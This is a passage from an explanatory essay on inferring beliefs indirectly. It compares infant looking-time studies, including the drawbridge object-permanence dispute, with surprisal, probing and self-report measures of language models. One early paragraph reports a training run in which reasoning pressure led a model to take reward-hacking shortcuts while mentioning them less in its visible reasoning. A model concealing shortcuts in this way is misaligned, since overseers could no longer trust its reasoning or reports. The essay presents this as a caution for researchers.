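# Inferring what a model believes from indirect measures: lessons from infant looking-time research

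## Why beliefs are inferred indirectly, and what the inference assumes

Developmental psychologists cannot ask infants what they understand about the world, so they often show a baby an event and time how long the baby looks. If babies look longer at a box that stays up in midair than at one that rests on a platform, a psychologist may conclude that the babies expected the unsupported box to fall. Artificial intelligence researchers make similar inferences about language models, which are programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. To find out what a model takes to be true, they examine quantities such as the probability the model gave to a sentence or the pattern of numbers the sentence produced inside it. Looking times, probabilities and these internal patterns are all indirect measures, which researchers take as evidence of a belief without asking the subject to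 state it.

Research on infant looking time began several decades before research on what models believe. Looking time became a reliable measure in the late 1950s, as Aslin recounts in *What's in a look?* (2007), and psychologists have since identified many mistakes that researchers can make with it. Anyone who infers a belief from a number can make some of these mistakes. Others depend on babies getting tired or bored, and may have no counterpart in a model.

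### Why asking is not enough

Infants cannot talk, and for the first months psychologists can learn little from what they do with their hands. Jean Piaget observed that babies under 8 or 9 months usually fail to search for an object they have just watched someone hide, and concluded that young infants cannot represent a hidden object as still existing. *The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm* (Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon, 2024) recounts an objection that the psychologist T. G. R. Bower raised in the 1970s, that the babies might lack only the motor skill to search. Bower's own experiments did not survive scrutiny, but his objection did, and it led psychologists to seek a response that even a 4-month-old can manage, such as looking.

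Unlike an infant, a language model will answer any question, but training shaped those answers, as it shaped everything else the model produces. Human writing is full of first-person reports of thoughts and feelings, and a model trained on it will produce such reports too. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) adds that the same model can play a character who claims to be conscious and a character who denies it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes accurate self-reports from grounded ones, which depend on the state they describe. Its example is a model that accurately describes itself as a transformer, the standard design for language models, because its developers trained it to give that description.

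Developers train models partly by scoring their outputs and making high-scoring behaviour more likely, and models come to take shortcuts that earn the score without doing the task as intended. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a small training run, outside any production model, that put direct pressure on the reasoning the model writes before its answer. During the run, the share of shortcuts that went unmentioned in that reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Hacking vocabulary became 61% rarer, while solutions with the marks of a shortcut became 26% more common. A researcher who had counted only the mentions would have concluded that the model was taking fewer shortcuts. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden, talk of shortcuts held roughly steady, so the pressure on the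 reasoning is the likely reason the model mentioned them less.

Models' reports can still be useful evidence of what they believe. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked a range of models 16 different questions about each of 500 cases, in three fields that included screening for kidney disease and the party game Werewolf. They then fitted one hidden number per case to represent the model's degree of belief. For the most capable models, that number predicted held-out answers, and the probabilities that models stated outright were relatively good measures of it. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, found that long training on a decision task can lead a model to report its learned preferences accurately, even without training on the reports. But both teams could confirm the reports only by comparing them with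 other evidence. Smolin and Wilder used the model's other answers, and Atkinson and colleagues used the preferences the model had learned in training. Stated beliefs therefore need to be checked like any other evidence.

### From a stimulus to a conclusion

To infer a belief indirectly, a researcher presents a stimulus that brings about some internal state in the subject. The state affects something the researcher can record, and the number recorded on one trial or input is the reading. To infer the state from the reading, the researcher needs a linking hypothesis, an assumption that connects the two, such as "people look longer at what they did not expect". The researcher then uses the inferred state to draw a conclusion about what the subject believes.

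Suppose a waiter wonders whether a customer has been adding up the prices and expects a bill of 14 euros. The waiter brings a bill for 19 euros and times how long the customer looks at it. The customer looks for six seconds, while most people take two, so the waiter concludes that the customer expected 14.

A waiter who sees a customer look at a 19-euro bill for a long time might infer that the customer had added up the order and expected a lower total. This inference could fail in five ways. First, the stimulus may be at fault, if the bill is hard to read because the printer was low on ink. Second, the long look may reflect a different internal state, if the customer finds 19 euros normal and is working out the tip. Third, the measurement may be wrong, if the waiter timed a bent head from across the room and the customer was looking at a phone for half that time. Fourth, the linking hypothesis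 that surprise lengthens looking may be false of this customer, who might react to a wrong total by dropping the bill at once and waving, so that a short look would be the sign of surprise. Finally, even if the other steps hold, the conclusion may claim too much, because the customer may have expected to pay less only from a vague sense that lunch here is cheap, without adding anything up.

That last failure is the hardest to catch, because better timing and a better printer do nothing about it.

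Many hidden causes can contribute to a single number, which Aslin calls "a many-to-one mapping problem" and illustrates with a political rally. A security guard, the candidate's husband and a member of the opposing party all wear eye-trackers as the candidate walks to the microphone. At first all three follow her face. Then the guard starts to scan the hands and faces of the people around her, while the other two keep watching her as she announces that she has won. They look at her in much the same way for entirely different reasons, since the husband is taking in her joy and the opponent is looking for something to use at the next election. Anyone who knows who the three people are can easily interpret their gaze, but nobody has that kind of background knowledge about a 5-month-old.

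Some linking hypotheses are better supported than others. If babies shown a striped patch beside a blank one pick out the stripes more reliably as the stripes get wider, it is reasonable to treat their success rate as a scale of how visible the stripes are. When both patterns are plainly visible, there is no such scale. Babies either prefer one more often than chance would allow or they do not, and the absence of a preference does not show that the two look the same to them, because they may see the difference and like both equally. Aslin advises keeping the linking hypothesis as conservative as possible and describing results in words that assume the simplest mechanism. In Aslin's view, the field's own vocabulary of "surprise", "reasoning" and "number sense" had come to assume much more than that.

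### Habituation and violation of expectation

Much of the infant evidence comes from two procedures. The older one relies on habituation, the decline in a response when a stimulus is repeated. *Connecting the Dots*, a review of visual tasks across development, gives the example of a baby who is shown a blue star repeatedly and looks at it for less and less time. If the baby then looks longer when a different stimulus appears, it must have kept some memory of the star and noticed the change.

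Under a common rule, a trial ends when the baby looks away for more than a second or two, and the habituation phase ends when average looking over three trials in a row has fallen to half the average of the first three. A baby who began with looks of 12, 10 and 8 seconds would continue until three successive looks averaged 5 seconds. *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times* explains that the rule is meant to bring every infant to a similar state, so that later differences reflect the test stimulus and not where each baby started. A positive result supports only the conclusion that the baby can tell the two stimuli apart. A negative result supports even less, since the baby may have missed the difference or forgotten the first stimulus.

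Researchers use a violation-of-expectation (VoE) test to infer an expectation. They compare responses to an event that fits the supposed expectation with responses to a matched event that violates it. In an experiment by Needham and Baillargeon that Margoni and colleagues describe, 4.5-month-olds watched a gloved hand let go of a box, either on a platform or in midair beside it. The box stayed put in both cases. The infants looked longer when it stayed in midair, and the psychologists concluded that the infants had expected it to fall.

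The two events differ in more than whether they break a law of physics. In one of them, the box is also in a different place, with nothing under it. A difference like this, which accompanies the difference being tested and could produce the result by itself, is called a confound. The ideal is a matched pair, two stimuli as alike as possible except for the feature in question, but it is hard to show a physical impossibility without changing something else. Needham and Baillargeon therefore ran a control in which the hand put the box in the same two positions but kept hold of it. The extra looking went away, so position alone had not caused it.

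Another way to avoid the confound is to keep the test events fixed and change what the infant knows beforehand. Kotovsky and Baillargeon showed 11-month-olds a medium-sized cylinder that rolled down a ramp and knocked a toy bug halfway along a track. Then either a small or a large cylinder knocked the bug all the way to the end. Infants looked longer when the cylinder was small. Other infants had first seen the medium cylinder knock the bug all the way to the end, and they looked equally long whether the test cylinder was small or large. The appearance of the small-cylinder event cannot by itself explain the first result, because the second group saw the same event and did not look longer.

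Margoni and colleagues stress that habituation tests depend on infants' interest in what is new, while VoE tests depend on their attempt to make sense of an unexpected event. Many VoE tests use few or no warm-up trials, but the first one, in which a screen appeared to rotate through a hidden box, habituated the infants beforehand. That overlap contributed to a long dispute about whether the infants were responding to novelty or trying to make sense of an unexpected event.

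In this literature, "surprise" means only that the infant detected a violation of an expectation. Babies who detect one seldom make a surprised face. The expectation can also be wrong. At about 6.5 months, infants expect a box to stay up if at least half of its bottom rests on something. Accordingly, 7.5-month-olds looked longer when a box balanced on only the middle third of its base, which is physically possible. This makes the VoE test a candidate measure of belief, which can be false, and not only of knowledge.

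Another limit is that researchers compare average looking times across groups. Their results can show that infants of some age tend to expect something, but usually not whether a particular baby does. *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (2021), which tests AI systems on scenes like those used in infant studies, points out that no looking time would count as a score of 100%.

### Readings from a language model

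A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. During training, developers run it over vast amounts of existing text and repeatedly adjust its internal settings to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. To write, the model picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

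These probabilities yield the indirect measure closest to looking time. The surprisal of a token is

surprisal = −log₂ p

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that in fact came next. The unit is the bit. Suppose a text begins "The ball dropped to the", and a model gives "floor" a probability of 1/4 and "ceiling" a probability of 1/64. Since 1/4 is 2 to the power −2, "floor" has a surprisal of 2 bits. Since 1/64 is 2 to the power −6, "ceiling" has 6. Every halving of the probability adds one bit, and a token the model was certain of has a surprisal of zero. The logarithm also lets surprisals add up where probabilities multiply: two tokens with probabilities of 1/4 and 1/64 have a joint probability of 1/256, which is 8 bits.

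Surprisal is easier to measure than an infant's looking time because it can be computed exactly, and nobody has to judge where an infant is looking. But people may take the name to mean that high surprisal reflects a violated belief, a linking hypothesis that is not part of the formula. A token can also be improbable because it is a rare word or because the phrasing is clumsy. High surprisal by itself therefore doesn't show that a model's belief about gravity was violated, just as a long look by itself doesn't show this for an infant.

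A researcher can also examine the model's internal computations. For each token it processes, the model computes a long list of numbers at every layer, called activations. Anyone with access to the model can record all of them, but they aren't labeled with what they represent. To find out whether they contain grammatical information, for example, a researcher collects the activations for many words whose grammatical category is known, trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the category from the activations, and tests it on examples not used in training. If the probe does well, the activations contain information about grammatical category that can be extracted.

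The probe may not have found the intended information. In the grammatical case, according to *Beyond Decodability* (2026), it may have learned to identify individual words, and a classifier that can recognise "table" doesn't need a general notion of a noun. This is the same kind of confound as the position of the midair box. The model may also not use the information that a probe extracts. According to *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), an accurate probe shows a correlation between activations and labels but gives no evidence that the model relies on it. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) introduced a direct check, removing the property from the activations to see whether the model's predictions get worse. High probe accuracy was a poor predictor of whether they did.

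### What "the model believes P" can mean

Much confusion comes from the inference's conclusion, because "the model believes P" can mean at least three things, which differ greatly in strength. Let P be "Canberra is the capital of Australia".

The weakest claim is that the model discriminates P from not-P. Something in it, a surprisal or a pattern of activations, differs between the sentence about Canberra and the same sentence with Sydney. Information theory gives this an exact form, which Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, sets out as mutual information:

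I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here H(X) is the entropy of X, the average surprise at learning its value, and H(X|Y) is the average surprise that remains once Y is known. Smoke carries information about fire because seeing smoke makes fire less surprising. If half the sentences in a test set are true, the truth of a sentence has an entropy of 1 bit. Activations that always showed whether a sentence was true would carry the whole bit, and activations unrelated to truth would carry none. But almost everything is correlated with something, so a model might separate the Canberra sentence from the Sydney one merely because one of them appeared more often in its training text.

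A stronger claim is that the model represents P as true. This requires an internal state that stands for Canberra being the capital, rather than for the sentence being familiar, well formed, or what the user wants to hear. Because a person can understand a claim and still reject it, the state also has to mark the claim as accepted, and it should do so across different wordings of the same fact.

Another claim is that the model uses P in what it does. For example, it addresses a letter to the Australian parliament to Canberra, and would address it elsewhere if its internal state were different. Yetman's account of representation includes use among its conditions. An internal state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal part in the mechanism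 behind that behaviour. A map of Toronto carries information about both the streets and the ink the printer had in stock, but it represents only the streets because those are what a walker uses it to navigate. Yetman presents the conditions as jointly sufficient for representation, and leaves open whether states that meet them are beliefs.

A person can tell two things apart without believing either is correct, and can believe one is correct without acting on it. A restaurant customer charged 19 when the total should be 14 can see that the numbers differ without knowing which is right. A customer who knows it should be 14 may still pay 19 to avoid a scene. Infant tests also target these abilities separately. A habituation test shows discrimination, a violation-of-expectation (VoE) test aims to show that the infant represents something as true, and Piaget's search task required the infant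 to act on it. Babies too young to pass the search task can still look longer when a hidden object seems to have vanished.

Indirect measures of a language model differ in how closely they are tied to its behaviour. Surprisal is calculated from the same probabilities the model uses to write, so a difference in surprisal is already a small difference in what the model would do. A probe's output has no such tie. To establish one, researchers use interventions such as steering, in which they change the activations along a chosen direction to see whether behaviour changes. In *Don't Ask* (2026), steering along directions taken from probes changed the numerical ratings that models gave when asked about themselves.

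Researchers disagree about how much of this a belief requires. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adopts a pragmatic view that goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, on which a system has a belief to the extent that treating it as a rational agent with that belief predicts its behaviour. On the rival view, a belief needs an internal structure that reflects the proposition. The choice between these views affects what a failed measurement means. On the pragmatic view, a model could hold a belief without any internal representation that researchers can easily find, so a probe's failure to find one would not show that the belief was missing.

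## The drawbridge experiment and the dispute over habituation and familiarity

A result that seems to detect a belief can be as hard to interpret as one that doesn't. Developmental psychologists argued for years over one such positive result, from the drawbridge experiment, which used a rotating screen. *Object permanence in five-month-old infants* (Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman, 1985) used the experiment to test whether babies too young to search for a hidden toy have object permanence, the knowledge that a hidden object still exists.

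### The screen and the box

The 21 infants were about five and a half months old. Each sat on a parent's lap facing a wooden screen hinged at floor level. The screen began flat, pointing toward the infant, then rose like a drawbridge and kept turning through 180 degrees until it lay flat on the far side, and swung back. The infants watched it until their looking had fallen by half, which took about seven trials on average.

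An experimenter then placed a yellow box behind the screen, where the infants could see it until the rising screen hid it. In the possible event, the screen turned 120 degrees, reached the box and swung back. In the impossible event, it turned the full 180 degrees as if the box were not there, then swung back to reveal the box intact. To create this illusion, the experimenters used a one-way mirror and a second, identical display without a box, and switched the lights in mid-turn to replace one view with the other. They also switched the lights during habituation, so that the slight flicker and noise would not be new to the infants at test.

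The infants saw the two events in turn, up to three times each, while observers who could not see the display timed their looking. The infants looked for about 25 seconds at the impossible event and 14 seconds at the possible one. If infants had no preference, a difference this large would occur in about 4 experiments out of 10,000.

Baillargeon and colleagues concluded from this difference that the infants believed both that the box was still standing behind the screen and that solid objects cannot pass through each other. An infant who lacked either belief would see nothing odd in the full turn.

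The design also seemed to rule out novelty as an explanation. The infants had just watched the full turn until they lost interest in it, while the 120-degree turn was new. Infants who attended only to the screen should therefore have looked longer at the possible event, but the infants looked longer at the impossible one.

The researchers foresaw another explanation, that infants find a long turn more interesting than a short one. They tested 22 other infants with the box beside the screen, out of its path, so that neither turn was impossible. This control group showed no overall preference, but those who saw the full turn first looked longer at it in the first pair of trials, a result that critics later emphasized.

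### Younger infants

In *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants*, Baillargeon (1987) repeated the test with younger infants and a better control. The box beside the screen in the earlier control might have drawn infants' eyes away from the screen, so the new control group saw the two turns with no box. Twelve infants of about 4.5 months looked for 29.2 seconds at the impossible event and 17.7 seconds at the possible one, in which the screen now stopped at 112 degrees. The twelve infants in the control group looked for 15.1 seconds at the full turn and 16.2 seconds at the shorter one.

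The youngest infants, between 3.5 and 4 months, showed no overall preference even with the box in place. But Baillargeon noticed that some of them had habituated faster than others. The nine fast habituators, who met the habituation criterion within six or seven trials, looked at the impossible event for 23.8 seconds and the possible one for 14.7. The eleven slow habituators, who took longer or never met the criterion, showed no reliable preference.

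Dividing infants into groups after seeing the results is risky, because a researcher who tries enough divisions will eventually find a pattern. Baillargeon therefore repeated the experiment with 24 new infants and a Mr. Potato Head toy in place of the box. The fast habituators again looked longer at the impossible event than at the possible one (22.0 seconds versus 14.2), and the slow habituators again did not.

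### How familiarity could produce the same result

The argument against novelty assumes that infants who have watched an event many times will prefer something new. But infants who are still taking in an event often show a familiarity preference, looking longer at what they have already seen. The psychologists Hunter and Ames had proposed a model of when each preference appears.

In the drawbridge experiment, the full turn is the familiar motion, and only the impossible event repeats it. An infant who ignored the box but was still learning about the full turn would look longer at the impossible event. The repeated motion, which was supposed to make the test strict, could therefore have produced the result.

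The habituation rule does not exclude this. Two infants who meet its criterion, a halving of looking time, may have taken in different amounts of what they saw. Some infants never meet it, including 20 of the 64 youngest in the 1987 experiments.

The 1987 results can't decide between the two explanations, because speed of habituation doesn't show which infants had fully habituated to the event. The familiarity explanation attributes the preference for the impossible event to incomplete habituation. The slow habituators showed no such preference, which counts against this explanation if they were the least fully habituated. But the fast habituators had watched the screen for less time in total, 181 seconds against 255 in the first of the two experiments, so they may have learned less about it.

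### Estimating familiarity and impossibility separately

Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, tried to separate the two explanations by using each event both for habituation and as a test. They described an infant's looking time at a test event as

looking time = L ± CS ± CB ± P

L is the infant's general level of looking. CS is the effect of a change in the screen's rotation since habituation, which they add if the rotation has changed and subtract otherwise. CB is the corresponding effect for the box, which they call a block. They add it if the box has appeared or disappeared since habituation and subtract it otherwise. P is the effect of impossibility, which they add for an impossible event and subtract for a possible one. CS and CB are positive for an infant who prefers novelty and negative for one who prefers familiarity.

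In the 1985 experiment, the infants habituated to the full turn without a box. The equation then gives

impossible event = L − CS + CB + P

possible event = L + CS + CB − P

and the difference between them is 2P − 2CS. The box is new in both events, so CB drops out. The observed difference of about 11 seconds fits P = 5.5 and CS = 0, which describes an infant who is surprised by the impossible event and indifferent to the change in rotation. It fits P = 0 and CS = −5.5 equally well, and that describes an infant who knows nothing about hidden boxes and prefers the familiar turn. With one habituation event and two test events, there is no way to tell these infants apart.

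Bogartz and colleagues therefore divided 36 infants into three groups of 12, habituated each group to a different event, and tested every infant once on each of four events. In the event labels, 180 and 120 are the degrees of rotation and "+ B" means the box was present, so 180 + B is the impossible event. The average looking times, in seconds, were as follows.

| Habituation event | Test: 180 | Test: 120 + B | Test: 180 + B | Test: 120 |
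|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 11.04 | 18.71 | 13.89 | 14.21 |
| 120 + B | 20.35 | 10.39 | 18.86 | 16.44 |
| 180 + B | 13.33 | 17.60 | 12.09 | 20.11 |

The top row contains the 1985 comparison, but the result was reversed. After habituating to the full turn, infants looked longer at the possible event (18.71 seconds) than at the impossible one (13.89 seconds), though with only 12 infants the difference was not statistically significant.

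In every row, the infants looked least at the event they had already seen and most at the event in which both the rotation and the box had changed. Averaged over the three groups, they looked no longer at the impossible event (about 15.0 seconds) than at the possible one (about 15.6 seconds).

The statistical tests led to the same conclusion. An F ratio compares the variation a term explains with the variation left over, and it averages around 1 for a term with no real effect. Adding CS and CB to the model improved its fit considerably (F(2,105) = 13.69), but then adding P made almost no difference (F(1,104) = .0097).

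The looking times in the table are also roughly symmetrical. Infants who habituated to the possible event looked at the impossible one for 18.86 seconds, and those who habituated to the impossible event looked at the possible one for 17.60 seconds. If impossibility had mattered as much as it appeared to in 1985, the first figure should have been about 11 seconds larger than the second. Infants would produce this symmetry if they were only comparing what is on the stage with a memory of what was there before.

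### Small groups and sorted infants

These results are weaker evidence than they appear from the F ratios. Each infant saw each test event only once, and the order of the events made the 1985 finding harder to reproduce. The researchers always began the test with a rotation the infant had not watched during habituation, so infants who had habituated to the full turn never saw the impossible event first. In Baillargeon's 1987 experiment with 4.5-month-olds, the infants who looked longer at the full turn were those who saw it first.

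The way Bogartz and colleagues sorted the infants is a more serious problem. They explained the reversed result in the top row as an average of two kinds of infant. Seven of the 12 preferred the new rotation, while the five who preferred the familiar one looked longer at the impossible event, as the infants in 1985 had.

But the researchers sorted the infants by how long they looked at the test events, which was the same behavior the researchers were trying to explain. An infant might look at the impossible event for 25 seconds because it is surprising, and at each of the other three events for 14 seconds. This infant would average 19.5 seconds on the two full turns and 14 on the two short ones, and so would be placed in the group that prefers the familiar screen, even though the longer looking came from surprise.

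The sorting also inflates the F ratio for CS and CB. The analysis gave each infant's CS and CB a sign that matched the infant's preferences at test, so even random variation would have looked like a preference of one kind or the other. Bogartz and colleagues anticipated this objection and pointed out that infants' CS estimates correlated strongly with their total looking time, which they thought chance variation could not explain. Their argument holds only if looking times vary equally from event to event, but longer looking times tend to vary more.

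The finding that P contributed nothing is harder to dismiss, because P also explained nothing in a model without CS and CB, where the sorting could not have absorbed its effect.

### Changing the number of trials

A second experiment avoids the sorting problem because Bogartz and colleagues assigned infants to groups at random. They showed 52 infants either three or seven trials of one rotation, with no box, and then tested them on the same four events.

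After three trials, infants preferred whichever rotation they had been watching. The average CS was −3.44 for those who had watched the full turn and −4.27 for those who had watched the short one. After seven trials, the averages were 0.61 and 3.83. The difference in looking time between the two rotations is twice CS, so infants who had watched the full turn three times looked at full turns for about 7 seconds longer than at short ones. With the box in place, these infants looked longer at the impossible event, while infants who had watched the full turn seven times looked longer at the possible one.

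This shows that a familiarity preference can produce the drawbridge result, but it is less clear that one did so in 1985. The infants in the 1985 experiment had watched the full turn about seven times, and in the new experiment seven trials were enough to remove the preference for it. But the two experiments used different screen speeds and maximum trial lengths, so the number of trials is only a rough guide to how much an infant had learned.

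Two other studies appeared in the same issue of *Infancy*. Schilling found that 4-month-olds preferred the familiar rotation after 7 trials and the new one after 12. This makes the familiarity explanation more plausible for Baillargeon's 4.5-month-olds, most of whom met the habituation criterion after an average of 6.6 trials. When Schilling familiarized some infants with the short turn, they looked longer at the possible event than at the impossible one. If surprise at the impossible event were the main influence on looking, changing the familiar rotation should not have reversed the preference.

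Cashon and Cohen used computer animations with 8-month-olds and allowed up to 20 habituation trials. The infants who habituated preferred novelty, while the infants who did not habituate looked longer at the full turns, a pattern that tended to reproduce Baillargeon's finding.

A year earlier, Rivera, Wakeley and Langer had concluded instead that infants simply prefer to watch more motion. They showed infants the test events without habituation, and the infants still looked longer at the impossible event, so familiarity built up during the experiment cannot explain the result. But when they removed the box in a second experiment, infants still looked longer at a 180-degree turn than at a 112-degree one.

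This conclusion does not fit well with the familiarity explanation. Bogartz and colleagues found no general preference for the longer turn in their data. They suggested that infants may respond to an event's surface features, such as the amount of motion, when they have nothing to compare it with, while infants who have just watched a similar event compare the two.

### What the control groups add to the argument

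The control groups provide the strongest evidence against both explanations. In a commentary in *Infancy*, the psychologist Yuko Munakata argued that perceptual explanations cannot readily account for these groups' results, and the equation that Bogartz and colleagues used shows why.

Suppose an infant has habituated to the full turn and then sees the two turns without a box. The equation gives L − CS − CB for the full turn and L + CS − CB for the short one, a difference of −2CS. The difference is also −2CS with a box in the screen's path, if impossibility has no effect. A preference for the familiar turn should therefore lengthen looking at the full turn by the same amount, whether or not the box is there. In Baillargeon's 1987 experiment, the 4.5-month-olds looked at the full turn 11.5 seconds longer than at the short one when the box was there, and 1.1 seconds less when it was not. A simple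 preference for motion can't explain this result either, because the screen moved identically with and without the box.

The critics replied jointly in *Reply to Baillargeon, Aslin, and Munakata* (Bogartz, Cashon and colleagues, 2000). They suggested that the box beside the screen had distracted the control infants from the rotation in the 1985 experiment. This is plausible, and Baillargeon removed the box from the 1987 control for that reason. They also said that habituating infants to the full turn in the 1987 control would cancel any preference for the longer motion. But the infants who saw the box had also habituated to the full turn, so this does not explain why the two groups differed.

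They also reported that the infants in Cashon and Cohen's study who had not habituated tended to prefer the full turn even without the box, as infants should if they prefer what is familiar. The trend was not statistically significant, and the group appears to have included about ten infants.

Their most ingenious alternative explanation was that infants watched the impossible event longer because the box was visible for less of each cycle. In the 1985 experiment, one cycle of the impossible event took 12 seconds and one cycle of the possible event took 8, and the infants could see the box for 2 seconds of each. An infant who wanted to look at the new box for 4 seconds would have had to watch the impossible event for 24 seconds and the possible event for 16. These figures are close to the observed 25 and 14, and an infant could produce them without believing that the hidden box was still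 there. The 1985 control group would show no such difference, since its box stayed in view throughout.

The 1987 experiment makes this explanation unlikely, because Baillargeon had made the timing of the two events more similar. The box was hidden for 8 seconds of a 10-second cycle in the impossible event and for 7 seconds of a 9-second cycle in the possible one. Given their looking times, the infants saw the box for about 50% longer in the impossible event. Bogartz and colleagues replied that the new timing created a different problem, because the screen now moved for a larger share of each cycle in the impossible event. But infants who watched the same screen movements without a box showed no preference.

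The critics had a sounder complaint about the statistics. Several looks from one infant are not independent pieces of evidence, and they argued that the original analyses treated them too much as if they were. The main test in 1985 used 83 degrees of freedom, which is roughly the number of independent pieces of information available to estimate chance variation. The critics put the correct number at 20. If they are right, the results are less certain than the published probabilities suggest, though the averages stay the same.

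They also called the finding fragile because, in their view, the 1987 infants looked longer at the impossible event only if they saw it first. The published figures don't support a claim this strong. Infants who saw the short turn first looked about equally long at both turns (20.2 and 19.7 seconds), but these averages combine infants who saw the box with infants who did not. If order mattered equally in both groups, the infants who saw the box and the possible event first would still have looked about 7 seconds longer at the impossible one. In the main 1985 experiment, the infants preferred the impossible event whichever they saw first.

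### Disagreement over what habituation does

Much of the rest of the exchange was about whether the critics had run a fair test. According to Bogartz and colleagues, Baillargeon objected that habituating infants to an impossible event would confuse them. Aslin, who later warned against describing infants' looking in terms such as "surprise", sided with Baillargeon and praised the 1985 design. Aslin thought that habituating infants to the impossible event tested a different question, whether a few minutes of impossible events can override months of experience with ordinary ones.

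The critics answered that an infant who knows a screen can't pass through a box should be surprised when it first appears to, and so should take longer to habituate to the impossible event. In their experiment, infants took an average of 6.75 trials to habituate to the impossible event and 7.58 to the possible one, and they spent less time overall looking at the impossible event. If Baillargeon was right that habituation trials are unnecessary, these early looks were themselves a test of object permanence, and the infants failed it. Each group had only 12 infants, and the difference in total looking fell just short of significance. Still, only the surprise explanation, not the familiarity explanation, predicts longer looking at the impossible event during habituation.

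Munakata thought the critics had not ensured that infants had enough time to look at the box and form an expectation before the screen moved. In Baillargeon's 1987 study, the screen did not move until the infant had looked into the display for 2 seconds. The 1985 study had no such rule. Like the critics' first experiment, it gave infants two short trials with the box beforehand.

The two sides also disagreed about how many habituation trials to give. Baillargeon thought a long habituation phase could be counterproductive, and called 20 trials "a staggering number to use with older infants". The critics replied that fewer trials make a familiarity preference more likely. Baillargeon's later work with Kotovsky and Needham had found that 6.5-month-olds preferred the impossible rotation after one habituation trial, but not after several. The critics took this as another sign of a familiarity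 preference that fades with exposure.

Defenders such as Margoni and colleagues argue instead that the effect might disappear with more trials because too much repetition makes infants process events superficially. They cite an experiment by Aguiar and Baillargeon in which 6.5-month-olds repeatedly saw a ball go into a short container wide enough for it. The infants then saw the ball go into two tall containers, one only half as wide as the ball, and looked equally at both. Aguiar and Baillargeon suspected that the infants had stopped checking whether the ball would fit. When they removed the container from the warm-up trials, new infants looked longer at the ball in the narrow container.

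This explanation is reasonable, but it makes the original claim harder to test. If too few warm-up trials can leave infants confused and too many can leave them inattentive, a defender can explain almost any failure after the fact. The explanation becomes persuasive when researchers predict which change will restore the effect and then find that it does, as Aguiar and Baillargeon did.

### Tests without habituation

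The simplest way to rule out familiarity built up during an experiment is to leave out the habituation trials. Baillargeon had already wondered in a 1987 footnote whether infants would have responded the same way without them, since the trials served mainly to accustom infants to the screen's odd motion.

Removing the habituation trials is not enough to fix the drawbridge experiment. When Rivera and colleagues removed them, infants looked longer at the impossible event, but they also looked longer at the longer rotation when there was no box. Without habituation, the results showed a preference for motion that infants had before the experiment began.

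Experiments with other events avoid this difficulty. The midair-box experiment described earlier had only test trials, so its infants could not have been responding to anything made familiar in the laboratory. But the box stayed in full view, so the result is evidence of an expectation about support, not of object permanence.

In 2004, Wang, Baillargeon and Brueckner filled this gap by giving 4-month-olds only test trials. The infants saw a wide object disappear completely behind a screen or into a container, and they looked longer when the screen or container was too narrow to hide it. To notice anything wrong, an infant would have to keep track of the object's width after it disappeared. No earlier trials had made one event more familiar than the other, so Bogartz and colleagues' explanation of the drawbridge result cannot explain this one.

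The critics had established that infants of this age sometimes prefer what is familiar, and that the original design could not separate this preference from surprise. They had not shown that familiarity caused the 1985 result, since it does not explain why the control groups behaved differently. They doubted that infants represent an object while it is hidden, but they did not defend Piaget's broader view that young infants have no mental representations at all, which they agreed most researchers had abandoned. The 2004 experiment is better evidence than the drawbridge experiment on whether infants represent hidden objects. Its remaining weakness is one that Rivera and colleagues found in the drawbridge experiment, which is that infants may prefer one display to another before any experiment begins.

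## What makes an infant keep looking

The drawbridge dispute was hard to settle partly because neither side could say how long an infant with a given expectation should look. Predicting that requires a more exact linking hypothesis that explains why an infant keeps looking at one moment and turns away at the next. Three influential accounts disagree even about whether infants should look longer at more surprising events.

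### A preference that changes direction

In their 1988 model of familiarity and novelty preferences, Hunter and Ames proposed that an infant's attraction to a repeated stimulus grows while the infant is still taking it in and fades once little is left to learn. The preference therefore shifts from the familiar to the new as exposure increases. Older infants make this shift sooner, and a more complex stimulus delays it.

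The idea had some experimental support. Hunter's group had let some infants habituate fully to a complex display of objects and interrupted others partway. The fully habituated infants then spent more time on new objects, and the interrupted infants spent more time on the familiar ones. Researchers have since used the model to explain findings on topics ranging from speech to social cognition, according to *ManyBabies 5* (Kosie, Zettersten and colleagues, 2023), a plan for a large test of the model.

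The model's weakness is that it does not specify when the shift happens. Call the exposure at which the preference crosses zero t*. The model implies that t* is smaller for older infants and larger for complex stimuli, but gives no value for any particular infant or stimulus. A researcher can conclude that infants had passed t* if they looked longer at the new stimulus, had not yet reached it if they looked longer at the familiar one, and were close to it if they looked equally at both. All three results fit the claim that the infants remembered the stimulus, but infants who remembered nothing would also look equally at both.

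*No evidence for familiarity preferences after limited exposure to visual concepts* (Raz, Cao and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from a 2009 study of how infants learn rules. Johnson and colleagues found a novelty preference among 8-month-olds in one condition, a familiarity preference among 11-month-olds in three, and no significant preference in four others. Age alone would suggest the opposite pattern, since older infants should reach a novelty preference sooner. Johnson and colleagues suggested that some rules were more complex than others and that older infants learned faster. This may be right, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and with two adjustable influences on t*, it is hard to imagine a pattern the model could not fit.

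The model predicts that as infants of one age see one stimulus for longer, their preference will never go back from the new to the familiar. To test this, researchers have to vary exposure deliberately. Kosie and colleagues report that studies have produced conflicting evidence on whether the shift from familiar to new occurs.

### Too predictable or too surprising

Hunter and Ames had no way to measure how complex a stimulus was for an infant. In *The Goldilocks Effect*, Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012) solved this problem for one kind of display by using event sequences simple enough that they could calculate each event's surprisal.

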